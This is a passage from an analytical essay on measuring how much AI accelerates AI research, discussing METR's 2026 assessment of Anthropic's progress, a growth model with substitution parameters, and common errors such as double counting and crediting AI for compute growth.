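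Anthropic's own assessments rose more slowly. In April it described AI's effect as "well short" of a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports, it considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but still not twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), cites two later estimates from Anthropic's system cards, a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and then about 1.7 times with a Haiku model.

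METR published the most thorough outside assessment on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not started growing faster, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI has changed the pace of a leading laboratory's progress.

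Public models alone are weaker evidence of acceleration. Thezvi accepts that one could read their scores as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate before or after it. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, but they could also exaggerate the acceleration if an analyst dated them by the end of training and older models by release, which often comes months later.

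METR's time horizons cannot currently settle the question. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reports that METR estimated Mythos Preview's horizon to be "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Models with 20-hour and 100-hour horizons might therefore look the same. The measured trend could flatten because METR had run out of hard tasks, even while progress was accelerating.

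### Does the estimate fit?

Benchmark scores rise with both better algorithms and more training computing power, so a 1.9-fold rise in their growth does not mean that m is 1.9. If only algorithmic progress sped up, it had to speed up by more than 1.9 times to make scores grow that fast.

Cunningham and colleagues treat a doubling of algorithmic efficiency and a doubling of training computing power as equally valuable. In natural logarithms, a yearly tripling of efficiency contributes 1.10 a year. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which contributes about 1.50. For the total of 2.60 to become 1.9 times as large while the contribution from computing power stays the same, algorithms would have to contribute 3.44, which means improving 3.1 times as fast as before.

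Anthropic may have expanded its training runs more slowly than this, and AI may not have caused the whole acceleration. The next table gives the m that AI would have to produce in each case.

| Part of the acceleration due to AI | Training computing power constant | Training computing power up 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Half | 1.45 | 2.1 |

With the central inputs, a laboratory's own algorithmic progress can speed up by a factor of at most 1.39, even if every other laboratory has the system too, which is just below the lowest figure in the table. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Reducing that to 8, in line with METR's earlier evidence that people overestimate their gains, gives m = 1.50 when σ is 0.5 and m = 2.07 when σ is 1.

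If METR is right, research labour is probably easier to substitute for computing power than the central estimate assumes. METR's finding that no significant bottleneck seemed likely to stop further progress also supports this. But the staff's 12-fold figure describes the newest model, while the growth in scores is an average over a year in which the staff mostly used weaker models. U was probably nearer 2 or 3 for much of that year, so even the calculation with σ at 1 may give too high a figure. Some of the difference could come from feedback, which the record includes but the estimate leaves out, and some from benchmark scores improving more than the underlying research.

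The central inputs are still possible. m would have to be only 1.25 at the bottom of METR's confidence interval if AI caused half of the acceleration and training computing power did not grow. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report keep outsiders from narrowing the range much further. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

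### Why a steady trend proves little

Before October 2025, AI was already taking over much of the coding at Anthropic without any obvious acceleration in its models. That is what one would expect if AI had almost no effect, but a large effect could produce the same record. The pace of progress itself grows at the rate:

λ · g_R − β · g_A

Here g_R and g_A are the growth rates of research effort and knowledge. The pace stays constant when the two terms are equal, whatever the extra effort consists of.

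If λ and β are both 1 in a field where efficiency triples every year, research effort must also triple every year to sustain that pace. People and chips might supply all of that growth, with no contribution from AI. Alternatively, people and chips might only double each year, with AI supplying a further 1.5-fold increase. The public would see the same straight-line trend in both cases. But if AI stopped contributing in the second case, progress after two years would be about 30 per cent slower than with AI.

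Estimates of algorithmic progress are too imprecise to help check this estimate. Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold gains a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. If progress went twice as fast, threefold gains a year would become ninefold, and both figures fall inside that interval. Published estimates for initial training alone range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. One reason is that nobody outside the companies knows how much computing power went into most recent models.

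Laboratories' unpublished data on their inputs and training runs would distinguish between the two explanations. If growth in the number of people and chips is enough to explain the trend alone, AI's effect was probably small.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest experiments that give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But the effect of doubling barely depends on σ, so asking about ten times the researchers would be more informative, although managers have less experience with changes that large.

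An interruption in access to a system could also serve as an experiment, if researchers did not switch to something else. In August 2026, OpenAI moved work on its Astra model into more secure research environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power used to train Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in the following week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power. Anyone using such an episode to estimate one system's value would have to measure the substitute as well.

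### Common errors

The easiest error to make is to mistake the speed of tasks for the speed of research. In the central example, this would make a 10 per cent gain for the field look like a 300 per cent gain. The usual sign of this error is that activity rises while work piles up somewhere else. The Decoder reported that human code review had become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A commenter on Kwa's note gave another sign, saying their team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

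Some estimates count the same input twice. If U already includes the work of AI agents, adding the agents to the field's effort as extra researchers counts them again. You can check for this by setting AI's contribution to zero in one place and seeing whether any of it remains elsewhere in the formula.

Forecasts can also count past acceleration twice. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives an example in which AI systems take one year to go from the level of a company's median employee to full automation of its AI research, while progress is three times as fast as normal. The gap between those levels is then worth three years of ordinary progress. If full automation later produces five years of ordinary progress in one year, AI systems will improve by 1.7 such gaps. A forecaster who forgot the earlier acceleration would treat the gap as one year of ordinary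 progress and predict five. Forecasters can check for this error by applying their method to a past year and seeing whether it gives a faster pace than the recorded one.

If the boundary is wrong, s and m describe different fields. A laboratory with 25 per cent of the research at the five leading companies may have only 17 per cent of all AI research. With the smaller share, the central system speeds up the wider field by 7 per cent rather than 10. METR's result describes one company, so it is also easy to apply too widely. If Anthropic's research effort had doubled and the other four companies had gained nothing, the five together would have moved only about 13 per cent faster. When an analyst has made this mistake, the laboratories' separate contributions usually add up to more than the field's total gain.

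If computing power grows while an AI system is in use, an estimate can wrongly credit the system with the speedup from the extra chips. Kwa gives an example based on Greenblatt's rule, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If researchers become 3.5 times as productive while computing power grows eightfold over two years, research becomes 5.1 times as fast. AI accounts for a factor of only 2, and the extra chips account for a factor of 2.55. An estimate that also shows a similar acceleration in the years before the system existed probably contains this error.

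Another easy mistake is to leave out other AI systems, including the developer's own earlier ones. Suppose that every laboratory already had tools that doubled its researchers' productivity, and that the new system raises this to fourfold in one laboratory. That laboratory's k rises from 1.33 to 1.6, a 1.2-fold improvement, and the field speeds up by 3.5 per cent instead of 10. This mistake shows up when the gains credited to successive or competing systems add up to more than AI's total contribution.
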